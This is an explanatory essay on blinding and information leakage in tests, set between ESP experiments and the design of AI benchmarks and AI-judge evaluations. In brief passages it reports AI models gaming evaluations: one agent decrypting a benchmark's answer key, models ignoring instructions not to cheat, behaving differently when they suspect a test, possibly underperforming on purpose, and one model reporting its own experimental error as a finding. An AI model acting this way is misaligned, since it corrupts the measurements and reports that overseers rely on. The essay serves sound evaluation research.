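A model that can refuse a harmful request can get a good safety score by refusing whenever it suspects a test. Ability tests are different, because recognising one doesn't tell the model the answer to a chemistry question, just as a card subject who knows it is a test still doesn't know the next card. Recognition can affect an ability score indirectly, if the model deliberately underperforms or if it looks for the answer key, as Claude Opus 4.6 did on BrowseComp.

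Recognizing a test does not always make a model look safer. Abdelnabi and Salem, in *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, point out that a model may comply more readily with a harmful request if it infers that there will be no real consequences. The kind of test the model takes it to be also matters. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it described a test of its limits.

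A simple formula shows why a high rate of recognition does not by itself mean that a score is inflated. Let *r* be the share of test conversations that a model takes for tests, *f* the share of real conversations that it mistakes for tests, and *d* the change in its refusal rate when it believes it is being tested. If the requests are otherwise alike,

refusal rate in the test − refusal rate in real use = (*r* − *f*) × *d*

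If a model recognised half of all tests (*r*), mistook a tenth of real conversations for tests (*f*) and refused 13.8 points more often when it suspected a test (*d*), it would look 5.5 points safer in the test than in use. If *d* is zero, there is no gap, even for a model that recognises every test. The AUROC studies measure how well a model can tell tests from real use when asked, which gives some information about *r* and *f* but none about *d*.

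## What cues reach the judge who does the scoring?

When a judge scores free descriptions or written answers, a cue that reaches the judge can produce a high score even if the test-taker learned nothing. The best-known case is a series of ESP experiments that the physicists Russell Targ and Harold Puthoff ran at the Stanford Research Institute in the 1970s.

### Session order in the remote-viewing transcripts

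Targ and Puthoff called the supposed ability remote viewing. As the National Academies chapter describes their method, the subject stayed in the laboratory with an experimenter while a team drove to a randomly chosen place, such as a shopping mall or an airport. Neither the subject nor the experimenter knew the destination. The subject recorded any impressions on tape, and afterwards everyone went to see the place. At the end of the series, a judge took all the transcripts to each place and ranked them by how well they matched it.

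The first subject, Pat Price, completed nine sessions. The judge ranked the right transcript first for seven of the nine places, where chance would give about one. Targ and Puthoff calculated the probability of such a result by chance as 0.0000029. Their early calculations treated the sessions as independent, but a judge who has matched a transcript to one place is unlikely to match it to another. When J. E. Kennedy (not the Kennedy of the whispering experiment) corrected for this, only two of the first six experiments remained significant, down from the five Targ and Puthoff had reported.

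Luck is still a poor explanation for Price's seven hits. Nine transcripts can be matched to nine places in 362,880 ways, and only 37 of those, about one in 10,000, get seven or more right.

The psychologists David Marks and Richard Kammann found a better explanation in the transcripts. Some included the date of the session, and others referred to earlier sessions, in one case to "yesterday's two targets". The judge also had a list of the places in the order the team had visited them, so anyone who could put the transcripts in order could pair them with the places without reading the descriptions. Marks and Kammann reported in Nature in 1978 that they had matched transcripts to places from these cues alone.

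Knowing the order of the visits can help a judge match transcripts to sites. Suppose a team visits a church, a swimming pool, a marina and a bridge. The judge has a list of the sites in the order they were visited and four undated transcripts, labelled A to D, in no particular order.

| What the judge notices | Matchings still possible | Average hits with the best guess |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24 | 1 |
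| In A, the experimenter mentions that this is the first session | 6 | 2 |
| B mentions "yesterday's two targets", so it is third or fourth | 4 | 2.25 |
| C compares the place with the marina they saw earlier, so it is fourth | 1 | 4 |

Transcript D contains no clue, but the judge can match it to its location by elimination. Shuffling the list of places would have made the remarks in A and B useless. The remark in C would still have shown that C does not describe the marina, but the average would have fallen to 1.11 hits.

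### The dispute over the edited transcripts

Targ and Puthoff accepted that the Price transcripts contained clues but denied that these were enough to explain the result. Charles Tart removed the clues and gave the edited transcripts to a new judge. In 1980 Tart, Puthoff and Targ reported in Nature that the new judge's matches were still above chance.

This was a sensible way to test the objection, provided Tart had removed all the cues. Marks could not check until 1985, when he obtained the edited transcripts. The following year he and Christopher Scott replied in Nature that the transcripts still contained cues, and that Targ and Puthoff's experiments had therefore not demonstrated remote viewing.

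Marks and Scott did not prove that the second judge used those cues. Matching transcripts from cues alone doesn't prove that the first judge used them either. But Tart, Puthoff and Targ had offered the new matching as evidence that the result survived without cues, which it could not be if cues remained. The 1988 National Academies chapter described the dispute over these cues as unsettled.

It gave more weight to an objection that Ray Hyman and J. E. Kennedy had each raised in 1979, about a problem that editing could not fix. Price saw each place after describing it. If the first was the Hoover Tower at Stanford, he was unlikely to describe a similar tower in the second session, so his second description would fit the first place badly. That would help the judge even if Price never mentioned the tower. In the extreme case, every description would plainly rule out all the earlier places,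 leaving only one possible matching, and the judge could get every session right.

John Palmer thought this was unlikely to matter much, citing a reply by Targ, Puthoff and Edwin May that the pool of places was large and included many similar ones. In its National Academies chapter, the subcommittee chaired by Hyman answered that each place still had its own combination of features. The leak remains, though Palmer's point is a reason to expect its effect to be small.

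A better design gives the judge a separate set of places for each session, as ganzfeld experiments do with pictures. The judge then compares one transcript with, say, four places, none of which the subject has already seen. A judge who guesses has a one-in-four chance of picking the right place.

Even an experiment without this flaw could leak information to the judges. In a long-distance test that Marilyn Schlitz and Elmar Gruber ran in 1980, Gruber, who had visited the target locations, translated the subject's descriptions into Italian for the judges. A translator who knows the target may unintentionally choose words that fit it. Schlitz and Haight repeated the test in 1984 without this translation problem. Palmer and the sceptical psychologist James Alcock agreed that it was the best-controlled remote-viewing experiment. Its result was marginally significant, but would not have been significant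 under a two-tailed test, which also allows for scores below chance.

### The order of two answers

A remote-viewing judge could use a cue to work out the correct match. An AI judge comparing two models' answers usually has no hidden answer key to discover, but something unrelated to quality, such as the order of the answers, their length or who wrote them, may change its verdict and raise one model's score at the other's expense.

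Judges, like test-takers, can have position habits. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models as judges on pairs of chatbot answers, showing each pair in both orders. A judge with no position habit would pick the first answer about half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within 0.2 percentage points of half, while Gemini 2.5 Flash was 12.5 points away and Qwen 3 8B was 19 points away. Both Flash and Qwen gave highly consistent verdicts when asked the same question again, so repeating a comparison in the same order would not have exposed their bias.

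A judge's preference for one position can also depend on the material. In Norman and colleagues' test, Claude Haiku 4.5 was only about four points from an even split. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries of news articles, its verdict depended on the order in 908 comparisons. In 794 of these it chose whichever summary came second, and in only one did it choose whichever came first.

To separate the effect of a cue from ordinary inconsistency, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, sent each original comparison twice and then sent it again with a cue added:

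excess = share of verdicts that change with the cue − share that change on plain repetition

Lukassen and colleagues counted a judge as biased only if they could be confident that a cue changed more of its verdicts than repetition alone did, by over five percentage points. For example, if a cue changed 12% of verdicts and repetition alone changed 4%, the difference would be eight points. By this measure, swapping the answers hardly affected the five language models from 2026 that they tested, but it affected all eight typed decision models, a cheaper kind of judge that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text.

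### Length, tone and formatting

Longer answers tend to receive better marks, but they may deserve them. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors and then rank all eight answers to each question. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.31 places in the ranking. Completeness was one of the marking criteria, so some of that rise could reflect better content. Norman and colleagues, however, found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges.

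Testers get clearer evidence by planting a cue, because they can change an answer's style without changing its substance. Lukassen and colleagues rewrote answers in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. When the better answer had such a tone, the accuracy of a typical decision model fell from 99% to 42%. The 2026 language models were less biased overall, but the same prompts tended to mislead both kinds of judge.

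Lukassen and colleagues cite two studies of human and model judges. Chen and colleagues (2024) found that fake references and rich formatting swayed both. Saito and colleagues (2023) found that models favour long answers more than people do.

### Models that judge their own answers

A model that prefers its own answers may simply have written the best ones. As *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out, a model that beats a much weaker rival every time can correctly choose itself every time. Ansari and colleagues therefore compared verdicts on the same answer:

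self-preference = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the model that wrote it

A positive result means that the author ranked the answer closer to first than the others did. All eight models had positive results, averaging 1.22 places out of a possible seven. Four of them show why it matters how one measures self-preference:

| Judge | Self-preference (places) | Share of rival answers it ranked below its own |
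|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 | 93.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.32 | 18.8% |

Opus 5 almost always ranked its own answer first, but the other judges also rated its answers highest on average. Qwen usually ranked its own answer near the bottom, though not quite as low as the other judges did. In simulated consultations with patients, the average self-preference was about half as large, between 0.53 and 0.62 places.

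These figures measure disagreement between the author and the other judges but do not show which side was right. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers when Ansari and colleagues published the results.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) found that, of 20 models, eight favoured their own output, nine marked it down and three showed no clear bias.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models each choose 20 items from a fixed list of 200 story elements instead of writing prose. Every model's selections used the same sentences, so writing style could not identify the author. All ten models then rated the selections on a seven-point scale. Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything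 the same marks. The average self-preference was then 0.003 points.

This suggests that much of the self-preference in other studies depends on how an answer is written, or on differences in quality that the measurements did not remove. The second possibility fits Ansari and colleagues' result less well, because they held the answer fixed.

### Epoch AI's tests of real work

Self-preference could also distort a comparison between models and people. The research group Epoch AI has models do tasks from its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judges the results by the standard it expects of its staff. If a model did the judging and favoured its own output, it might approve work that Epoch would reject.

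*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, and none met that standard, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round in which GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but allowed them too little text, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. If it had also graded the report, it might have missed the error again.

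Using human graders would not by itself make such a test blind. A grader at Epoch could probably tell a colleague's tidy chart from Fable 5.1's cluttered one, and might have a stake in which was better. The standard list of requirements limits the effect of this, because a grader has to say which requirement the work failed to meet.

### Swapping the order

The usual remedy for position bias is to ask for every verdict twice, swapping the order of the answers, and to count a win only if the same answer wins both times. Norman and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which this correction raised judges' consistency from roughly 60% to 85%.

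If a judge's verdict changes when the order of the two answers is swapped, treating it as a tie loses little information. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), verdicts that changed matched the reference answer only 47% to 51% of the time, which is about chance, while those that stayed the same matched it 60% to 69% of the time. But ties can be common. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found inconsistent verdicts on 25% of pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 76% for the much older Llama 3 8B.

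Swapping does nothing about length, tone or authorship, because these move with the answer.

### Removing names and style marks

Removing names prevents a judge from reacting to a label. In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues labeled selections for the judge as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", sometimes falsely. The "own" label raised scores by 0.29 to 0.57 points on the seven-point scale, regardless of the selection's true source.

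But hiding names did not reduce the bias in Ansari and colleagues' study. On the 200 questions in this comparison, average self-preference was 1.24 places with the names hidden and 1.15 with them shown. The labels may have had less effect there because the judge saw product names, which it might not connect with itself, whereas Chae and colleagues told their judge that the work was its own.

Removing names only partly blinds a test, because a judge can still recognise a model from its prose. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), models showed more self-preference on outputs they correctly identified as their own. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) reduced self-preference by replacing some words with synonyms. It then had the judge rewrite a rival's answer in the judge's own style, which should have removed any remaining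 difference in wording, but self-preference increased.

The paper's explanation is that a judge also favours answers whose content it agrees with, and that this matters more once the answers share a style. A model presumably includes what it considers important in its own answer and looks for the same things when it judges. Rewording an answer cannot hide this similarity unless it also changes the content.

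### Adjusting for style

Testers can also leave the answers as they are and estimate how much style affects the verdicts. A common model for comparisons between A and B is

log(P(A wins) / P(B wins)) = (*s*_A − *s*_B) + *c* × (*x*_A − *x*_B)

Here *s* is a model's quality score, *x* is a feature such as length, and *c* is the effect of that feature, estimated from many comparisons. The tester then ranks the models by *s* alone. Suppose A beats B in 60% of comparisons, and A's longer answers alone would win 55% of comparisons between equally good models. Subtracting the effect of length lowers A's adjusted win rate to about 55%.

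Chatbot Arena introduced an adjustment of this kind for its human votes in 2024. That year, Dubois and colleagues adjusted for length in AlpacaEval, a benchmark with an AI judge, and the correlation between its ranking and Arena's rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Such adjustments can overcorrect. If longer medical answers are better because they mention more of the risks, adjusting for length scores them too low.

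### A fixed reference and outside judges

A reference answer leaves the judge less room for preference. In answer matching, for example, the judge only has to compare an answer with the correct one. General criteria restrict the judge much less. Ansari and colleagues found an average self-preference of 1.26 places when judges ranked answers without any criteria, almost the same as the 1.22 places with them. Even a reference answer may not prevent self-preference in open-ended tasks. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which tested models that judge descriptions of images, found self-preference with and without a reference answer.

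The simplest protection is to ignore a model's verdict on its own answers. This can matter even with a panel of eight judges. In Ansari and colleagues' overall ranking, GPT-5.6 Sol had an average rank of 4.30, just ahead of Claude Sonnet 5 at 4.39. Leaving out each model's own verdict adds an eighth of its self-preference to its average rank, which moves Sol to about 4.67 and Sonnet to 4.47, putting Sonnet ahead.

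## Can blinding be made to work?

Blinding works when it closes the channel that carries the answer and leaves the rest of the test unchanged. In a clear early example, from Berlin in 1904, a horse named Hans seemed able to read, count and do sums. Hans tapped out his answers with a hoof, and his owner, Wilhelm von Osten, believed the horse could think for himself.

### Clever Hans

In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes testing the horse both when the questioner knew the answer and when nobody present did. For sums in the second condition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans had heard both.

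| Task | Correct when the questioner knew | Correct when nobody knew |
|---|---|---|
| Read a number on a card | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Find a written word | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Add two numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Count balls | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Hans needed a questioner who knew the answer. Pfungst alternated trials in which the questioner knew it with trials in which the questioner did not, so tiredness or a bad mood could not explain the failures.

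To find out how Hans got the answers, Pfungst fitted the horse with blinders 15 centimetres square. Hans was right in 89% of the 56 trials in which he could see the questioner, but in 6% of the 35 in which he could not. He wore the blinders in both cases, so discomfort cannot account for the difference.

Pfungst found the cue by watching von Osten, who leaned forward very slightly after asking a question. Hans then began to tap, and stopped when von Osten's head jerked up a little at the right number. Other successful questioners made the same movements without knowing it. Pfungst could get whatever answer he liked by making the movements on purpose, and could make Hans fail by suppressing them. Onlookers who did not know about the movements never noticed them.

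An earlier attempt with smaller blinders shows how leaky blinding can mislead. In 39 of 108 trials, Pfungst could not tell whether Hans had looked around them. Hans answered correctly in 72% of those trials, compared with 24% of the 25 trials in which he clearly could not see the questioner. Anyone who treated both groups as blind would have found about 53% correct and concluded that Hans did not need to see the questioner. Newspapers did report that he could answer in blinders.

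Von Osten had also run his own control. He thought Hans heard questions that he spoke only inwardly, so he tried blocking the supposed sound, for example by closing his nose and mouth. Hans got 19 of 20 questions wrong when von Osten believed the sound was blocked, and all 28 right when he believed it was not. When Pfungst repeated the tests, Hans answered correctly in both conditions. Von Osten was the source of the cue, and he knew which result to expect each time.

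Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, use Hans as a warning against crediting AI systems with abilities they lack. They also describe the opposite mistake of missing a real ability. Dogs failed an early test of whether they could keep track of a hidden reward, apparently because the container that carried it distracted them. Blinding can lead to the same mistake if it disrupts the test-taker. Pfungst could rule this out because Hans still did well while wearing blinders whenever the questioner was in view.

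### The Transparent Psi Project

In 2011 Daryl Bem published nine experiments that seemed to show people sensing future events. In the first, the subject saw two curtains on a screen and guessed which one hid a picture. The computer chose the side at random only after the guess. Bem reported 53.07% correct guesses in 1,560 trials with erotic pictures, where chance would give 50%. As with Schmidt's lamps, nobody could see or overhear the answer before the guess, because it did not yet exist. Researchers could still bias the result by stopping at a lucky moment, choosing a favourable analysis or altering the data.

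In the Transparent Psi Project, Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues repeated this experiment in ten laboratories (*Raising the value of research studies in psychological science*, 2023). A panel of 15 supporters and 14 opponents of the ESP interpretation, with Bem among them, agreed on the design. The researchers preregistered the study, fixing and publishing the analysis and stopping rules before they collected any data.

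The researchers also made tampering with the data detectable. The experiment ran on a central server, which sent the results straight to GitHub, a website that records every change to a file. Anyone could follow the results there as they came in. Each experimenter had to submit a video of a practice session, and outside auditors checked the software, the data and the videos.

The 2,115 participants guessed correctly in 49.89% of 37,836 trials. That is about 42 fewer hits than the 18,918 expected by chance, a difference of less than half a standard deviation. Bem's hit rate would have produced about 1,160 more hits than expected by chance.

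The one notable fault the auditors found was that the server overwrote its access log every few days, so nobody could confirm from the log who had logged in. The IT auditor still thought an undetected change very unlikely, because other records would have revealed it. The study was very likely to detect a true hit rate of 51%, but if the true rate were 50.2%, it would have wrongly found strong support for chance more than half the time.

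The project does not show what produced Bem's 53.07% hit rate. Sensory leakage cannot explain it, because the computer picked the target after the guess. His result was about 2.4 standard deviations above chance, so luck, perhaps helped by flexible analysis, is a plausible explanation.

*Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental protocol* (Walleczek, von Stillfried and colleagues, 2025) reports three more replications, which found no above-chance effect. The first, with 37,836 trials, gave 49.48%, which suggested an effect in the wrong direction. A second, with 127,000 trials, seemed to confirm it with 49.65% (p = 0.013), but a third, with 217,800 trials, gave 50.07%. The researchers also had a random event generator make the guesses instead of a person. A machine presumably has no ESP, so a score away from 50% would have exposed a bias in the procedure, much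 as Rhine's recut packs checked the chance level. *Transparent Psi Project*, an article in the Psi Encyclopedia, reports null results for the runs without participants.

### What believers in ESP reply

One reply is that a single null result is weak evidence against many positive ones. A 2016 analysis of 14 experiments of this type found an overall effect, but those experiments had 863 participants in total, fewer than half as many as the Transparent Psi Project, and none had comparable safeguards.

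Another reply is that people who score above chance and people who score below it cancelled each other out. If the sample had contained both, people who did well on odd-numbered trials should also have done well on even-numbered ones. Kekecs and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.026 between the two. Each person completed few trials, so this is a weak test of individual differences, but the spread of scores also looked like what guessing would produce.

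Patrizio Tressoldi, an Italian psychologist whose laboratory took part, argues that the project should have tested selected subjects in a state of consciousness that favours ESP, as in the ganzfeld, because ESP is most likely to appear under those conditions. This is a reasonable case for another experiment with the same safeguards, but it does not explain why Bem got a positive result with ordinary students in an ordinary state.

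Dean Radin, another parapsychologist, objects to the safeguards. He argues that strict preregistration and exhaustive recording rest on the assumption that observing a system does not affect it, which he considers a poor assumption for ESP. Rabeyron (2020) likewise argues in *Why Most Research Findings About Psi Are False* that psi results lead to a paradox about whether the scientific method suits psi research.

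An effect that weakens under observation is logically possible, but a leak or a biased analysis also disappears when researchers tighten their controls, so the disappearance cannot favour ESP over those explanations. Radin's argument may keep a null result from counting against ESP, but it gives believers no way to show that the earlier positive results came from ESP.

### Checking a blind

Researchers can check a blind by asking people what they think it is hiding. In clinical trials, they ask patients or doctors to guess who received the real treatment. An index that the statistician Heejung Bang proposed in 2004 turns the guesses in each group into a number:

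blinding index = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) / everyone asked, including those who answered "don't know"

The index is 1 if everyone guesses correctly, −1 if everyone guesses wrongly, and 0, the ideal, if guesses split evenly. *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials* (Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang, 2025) mentions a rough rule that a blind has succeeded if the index lies between −0.2 and 0.2.

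They apply it to an American trial in which cardiologists reviewed initial interpretations by either an AI system or a sonographer, a specialist who takes ultrasound scans. The cardiologists then guessed the source:

| True source | Guessed AI | Guessed sonographer | Don't know | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 557 | 427 | 756 | (557 − 427)/1,740 = 0.07 |
| Sonographer | 418 | 573 | 764 | (573 − 418)/1,755 = 0.09 |

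Both values pass the rough rule, but neither is quite zero. About 57% of the cardiologists' definite guesses were correct, more than chance would explain in a sample this size, so a little information about the source was getting through. The same check would suit AI judges that compare answers with the names removed.

The index can mislead when most people favour one guess. *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* (Petroff, Bacak and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an acupuncture trial. In the acupuncture group, 33 patients guessed correctly and 11 wrongly, for an index of 0.5. In the sham group, 9 guessed correctly and 36 wrongly, for an index of −0.6. Both values suggest that blinding failed, but the patients were simply optimistic, with 75% of the acupuncture group and 80% of the sham group believing they had received acupuncture.

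Petroff and colleagues therefore subtract one percentage from the other:

simple index = share of group A who guess A − share of group B who guess A

For the acupuncture trial this gives 0.75 − 0.80 = −0.05, close to a perfect blind. They also advise against offering "don't know" as an answer, because how often patients choose it depends on how staff ask the question. In their own trial, 29% of patients chose it at one hospital and 72% at another.

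The simple index is also the right one for evaluation awareness. If group A is tests and group B is real conversations, the index equals *r* − *f* in the earlier formula for how much safer a model looks in a test. A model that recognises half of all tests and mistakes a tenth of real conversations for tests has a simple index of 0.4. Bang's index for the tests alone would be 0, which looks like a perfect blind. Both indices depend on the model answering honestly.

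### Private test sets

The most direct way to blind a model to a benchmark is never to publish its questions or answers. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation in several languages, keeps every scored question private. Its makers plan to publish only sample items never used in the live test, including 10 to 20 grammar questions per language.

Private questions still have to reach the model being tested. If the model runs on its developer's servers, the developer receives the questions and could keep them to train on later. Replacing the questions regularly would limit the damage. *M-GATE* does not yet do this and acknowledges that some exposure remains.

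*QuArch* (2025), a computer architecture benchmark, addresses a similar leak, in which the answer key can escape through the model that grades the answers. This judge has to see the key, so users must run it on their own machines or through a service that guarantees not to train on what it receives. With a service, the key is protected only by a promise, which outsiders usually cannot check.

*QuArch* and *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on second-language education, both combine public questions with a private set. To appear on the *QuArch* leaderboard, developers must submit their models for testing on its private questions. *L2-Bench* publishes 1,000 tasks with reference answers and holds back others of the same kind to check for contamination later.

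Comparing the two sets lets us estimate the missing baseline, the score without a leak. Suppose a model scores 80% on 1,000 public questions and 70% on 200 private ones of equal difficulty. The difference is about 2.9 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be luck. By the first section's formula, the 10-point gain is *L* times the 30% of questions that the model would otherwise have missed, so *L* is about one-third. With only 200 private questions, a 3-point gap would be too small to distinguish from chance.

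This estimate may be too low, because practice on the public questions can also raise the score on similar private ones, as it did for Olmo 3.

### Do private benchmarks last longer?

A benchmark stops being useful for ranking models when the best ones all get nearly the same score. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), call this saturation and measured it on 60 language benchmarks. They compared the best model's score with the fifth-best:

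*R* = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

saturation index = exp(−*R*²)

The index is 1 when the two scores are equal and approaches 0 as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues rated saturation as high or very high when the index was at least 0.7, as it was for 29 of the 60 benchmarks. They found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, and concluded that secrecy alone does not prevent it.

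The comparison is weak because it covers 56 public benchmarks and only four private ones. Even if privacy halved the share of saturated benchmarks, from about 48% to 24%, the expected number among the four would fall only from about two to one. The study provides no evidence that private benchmarks last longer, but it also can't show that they saturate equally fast.

The index also depends on Akhtar and colleagues' debatable decision to use the square root of the number of questions, which they made to stop very large benchmarks from dominating the analysis. A test with 1,000 questions therefore counts as if it had about 32. If the best model scores 90% on such a test and the fifth-best 86%, the index is 0.79, and the benchmark counts as saturated. If the calculation used all 1,000 questions, the index would be below 0.001. Both methods put the benchmarks in a similar order, but only 18%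 of the benchmarks fell into the same one of five categories under both.

Even a perfect measure of saturation would not measure leakage. Models may score close together near the top because they have mastered the task, even on a private benchmark that has never leaked. A leak can also reduce saturation if it widens the gap between leading models by helping one more than the others. The finding is therefore compatible with the view that private questions prevent contamination, but it gives reason to expect that their owners will still have to replace them, either because models improve or because developers practise on similar material.

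### New questions and altered ones

A question written after a model finished training cannot be in its training data. Bem's experiment had a similar protection, since the target did not exist when the subject guessed. Qwen2.5's poor results on newly created mathematics problems, described earlier, show that new questions can expose a score that came from memory.

The protection is temporary. Once the tester publishes the questions, later models can train on them, and an agent with a browser can find any published solutions at once. Developers also keep updating their models, so a tester has to know the date of the latest training data, not just the model's release date.

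A tester can also alter an old question, but Singh's experiment with arbitrary keys and values showed that rewording it is not enough. The alteration has to change the correct answer, as the edited rule in Terminal-Bench did, so that a model relying on memory gets it wrong.

A tester who changes an answer must also check that the new question is sound and no harder than the original. Ovcharov found that merely removing the questions one model can guess leaves cues that a stronger model can use.

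### Canary strings, encryption and network limits

A canary string is a unique sequence of characters that benchmark authors put in their files. *L2-Bench* publishes one on the page that describes its data. A developer can search the training text for the string and discard any document that contains it, without comparing every document with every test question.

The string can also help detect a leak. Nobody could guess a long random sequence, so if a model completes one correctly, the sequence must have been in its training data. This does not prove that the test questions were there too, because the string may have appeared in a discussion of the benchmark. A canary can block a leak only if the developer searches for it, and the search finds only copies that still contain the string. A program that rewrites test questions, like the one that produced Soofi S's training data, can easily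 omit it.

Encryption can keep readable answers out of training data even if a developer does not filter it. *QuArch* stores its solutions as encrypted files and decrypts them only in the computer's memory during scoring, so a program that collects web pages would pick up unreadable text. The scoring program still needs the decryption key, and an agent that can reach both the key and the file can read the answers, as Claude Opus 4.6 did with BrowseComp. Testers can reduce this risk by scoring on a separate machine that the agent cannot reach. Encrypting the solutions does not hide the questions, so *QuArch* also restricts access to the benchmark itself.

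Cutting off the network stops an agent from looking up answers, and does so more reliably than an instruction not to cheat, which models in the Cybench study sometimes ignored. It doesn't stop the model from remembering answers or finding them in the test's own files. A test of web research needs the network, so the tester can only block known sources of the answers, as Anthropic did when it reran the leaked BrowseComp questions. A copy on an unfamiliar website may still get through.

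### An answer key with a ceiling

In *How Can I Publish My LLM Benchmark Without Giving the True Answers Away?*, Takashi Ishida and colleagues (2025) propose publishing a benchmark with its true answers partly hidden. They change each question so that it has several valid answers, then choose one at random for the answer key.

For example, a tester might ask a model to multiply 7 by 8 and add either 1 or 2. Both 57 and 58 are valid, and the tester tosses a coin to decide which one goes in the key. If the key contains 58, someone who reads it cannot tell whether the product is 56 or 57. A model that calculates the product correctly still has only a 50% chance of matching the key.

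If *a* is the share of questions the model can really solve, and it gets no credit on the others, its expected score is *a*/2. Even a perfect model averages only 50%, unless it has seen the key. On 1,000 questions, the standard deviation at that ceiling is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) = 0.0158, or 1.58 percentage points

A score of 60% is therefore about 6.3 standard deviations (10/1.58) above the highest average an honest model should reach. Luck can't reasonably explain that, so the likely cause is a leak. An ordinary benchmark has no such limit, because an honest model could in principle score 100%.

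The method catches large leaks more easily than small ones. If a share *L* of the key has leaked, the expected score is

*L* + (1 − *L*) × *a*/2

A perfect model would reach 60% if a fifth of the key had leaked. A model that can solve 60% of the questions would score 30% without a leak, so more than 28% of the key would have to leak before its expected score passed the 50% ceiling. A smaller leak would inflate its score undetected, and a developer with the key could avoid detection by keeping the score just under 50%.

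The random key also makes it harder to compare models that haven't seen it. Two models that can solve 90% and 80% of the questions would score 45% and 40%. On 1,000 questions, the gap shrinks from about 6.3 standard errors to 2.3, so the tester needs many more questions to rank the models with the same confidence.

The ceiling holds only if the choice of answers is random. If the key contained 57 more often than 58, a model that also tended to give the smaller number could average more than 50% without having seen the key. The method also can't detect a model that learned the underlying facts from a copy of the original benchmark, since that model would still have to guess which valid answer the key contains.

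### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

*M-GATE* describes a tension between keeping questions out of training data and letting others check the results, which usually requires releasing the benchmark data. Open access helped people find the GPQA questions in Soofi S's training data and the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified. If a private benchmark has similar faults, only its owner can notice them.

The owner of a private benchmark may have little reason to look for problems with it. Stoltz and colleagues warn that the people who evaluate language models often stand to gain from the results. An owner that also sold a model could choose questions that favored that model, and nobody outside the company could tell.

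*M-GATE* offers two substitutes for access to the questions. It compares its panel of AI judges with professional annotators, and it describes its method in enough detail for another team to build a similar test. Both are useful checks on the method, but if the second team's test ranked the models differently, readers would not know whether the original contained errors or the new questions were just different. *M-GATE* also lets companies arrange tests of unreleased models, which could give them the kind of private feedback that caused the dispute over Chatbot Arena.

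The Transparent Psi Project faced a milder version of this conflict, because it had to protect its participants' identities. It encrypted the session times and kept most of the training videos private, but let the outside auditors watch them. A benchmark's owner could likewise let independent reviewers inspect the questions under a confidentiality agreement. Any reviewer could leak the questions, so a few trusted reviewers would be safer than a large panel.

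The owner could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the test before using it. This is a short code that a program calculates from the file, and any change to the file produces a different code. The code reveals nothing useful about the questions. When the owner retires the test and publishes it, anyone can recalculate the code to confirm that the questions and answers are the originals. Outsiders could then look for faulty items and recalculate the scores from the models' saved answers. Until then, they would have to trust the owner and the reviewers.
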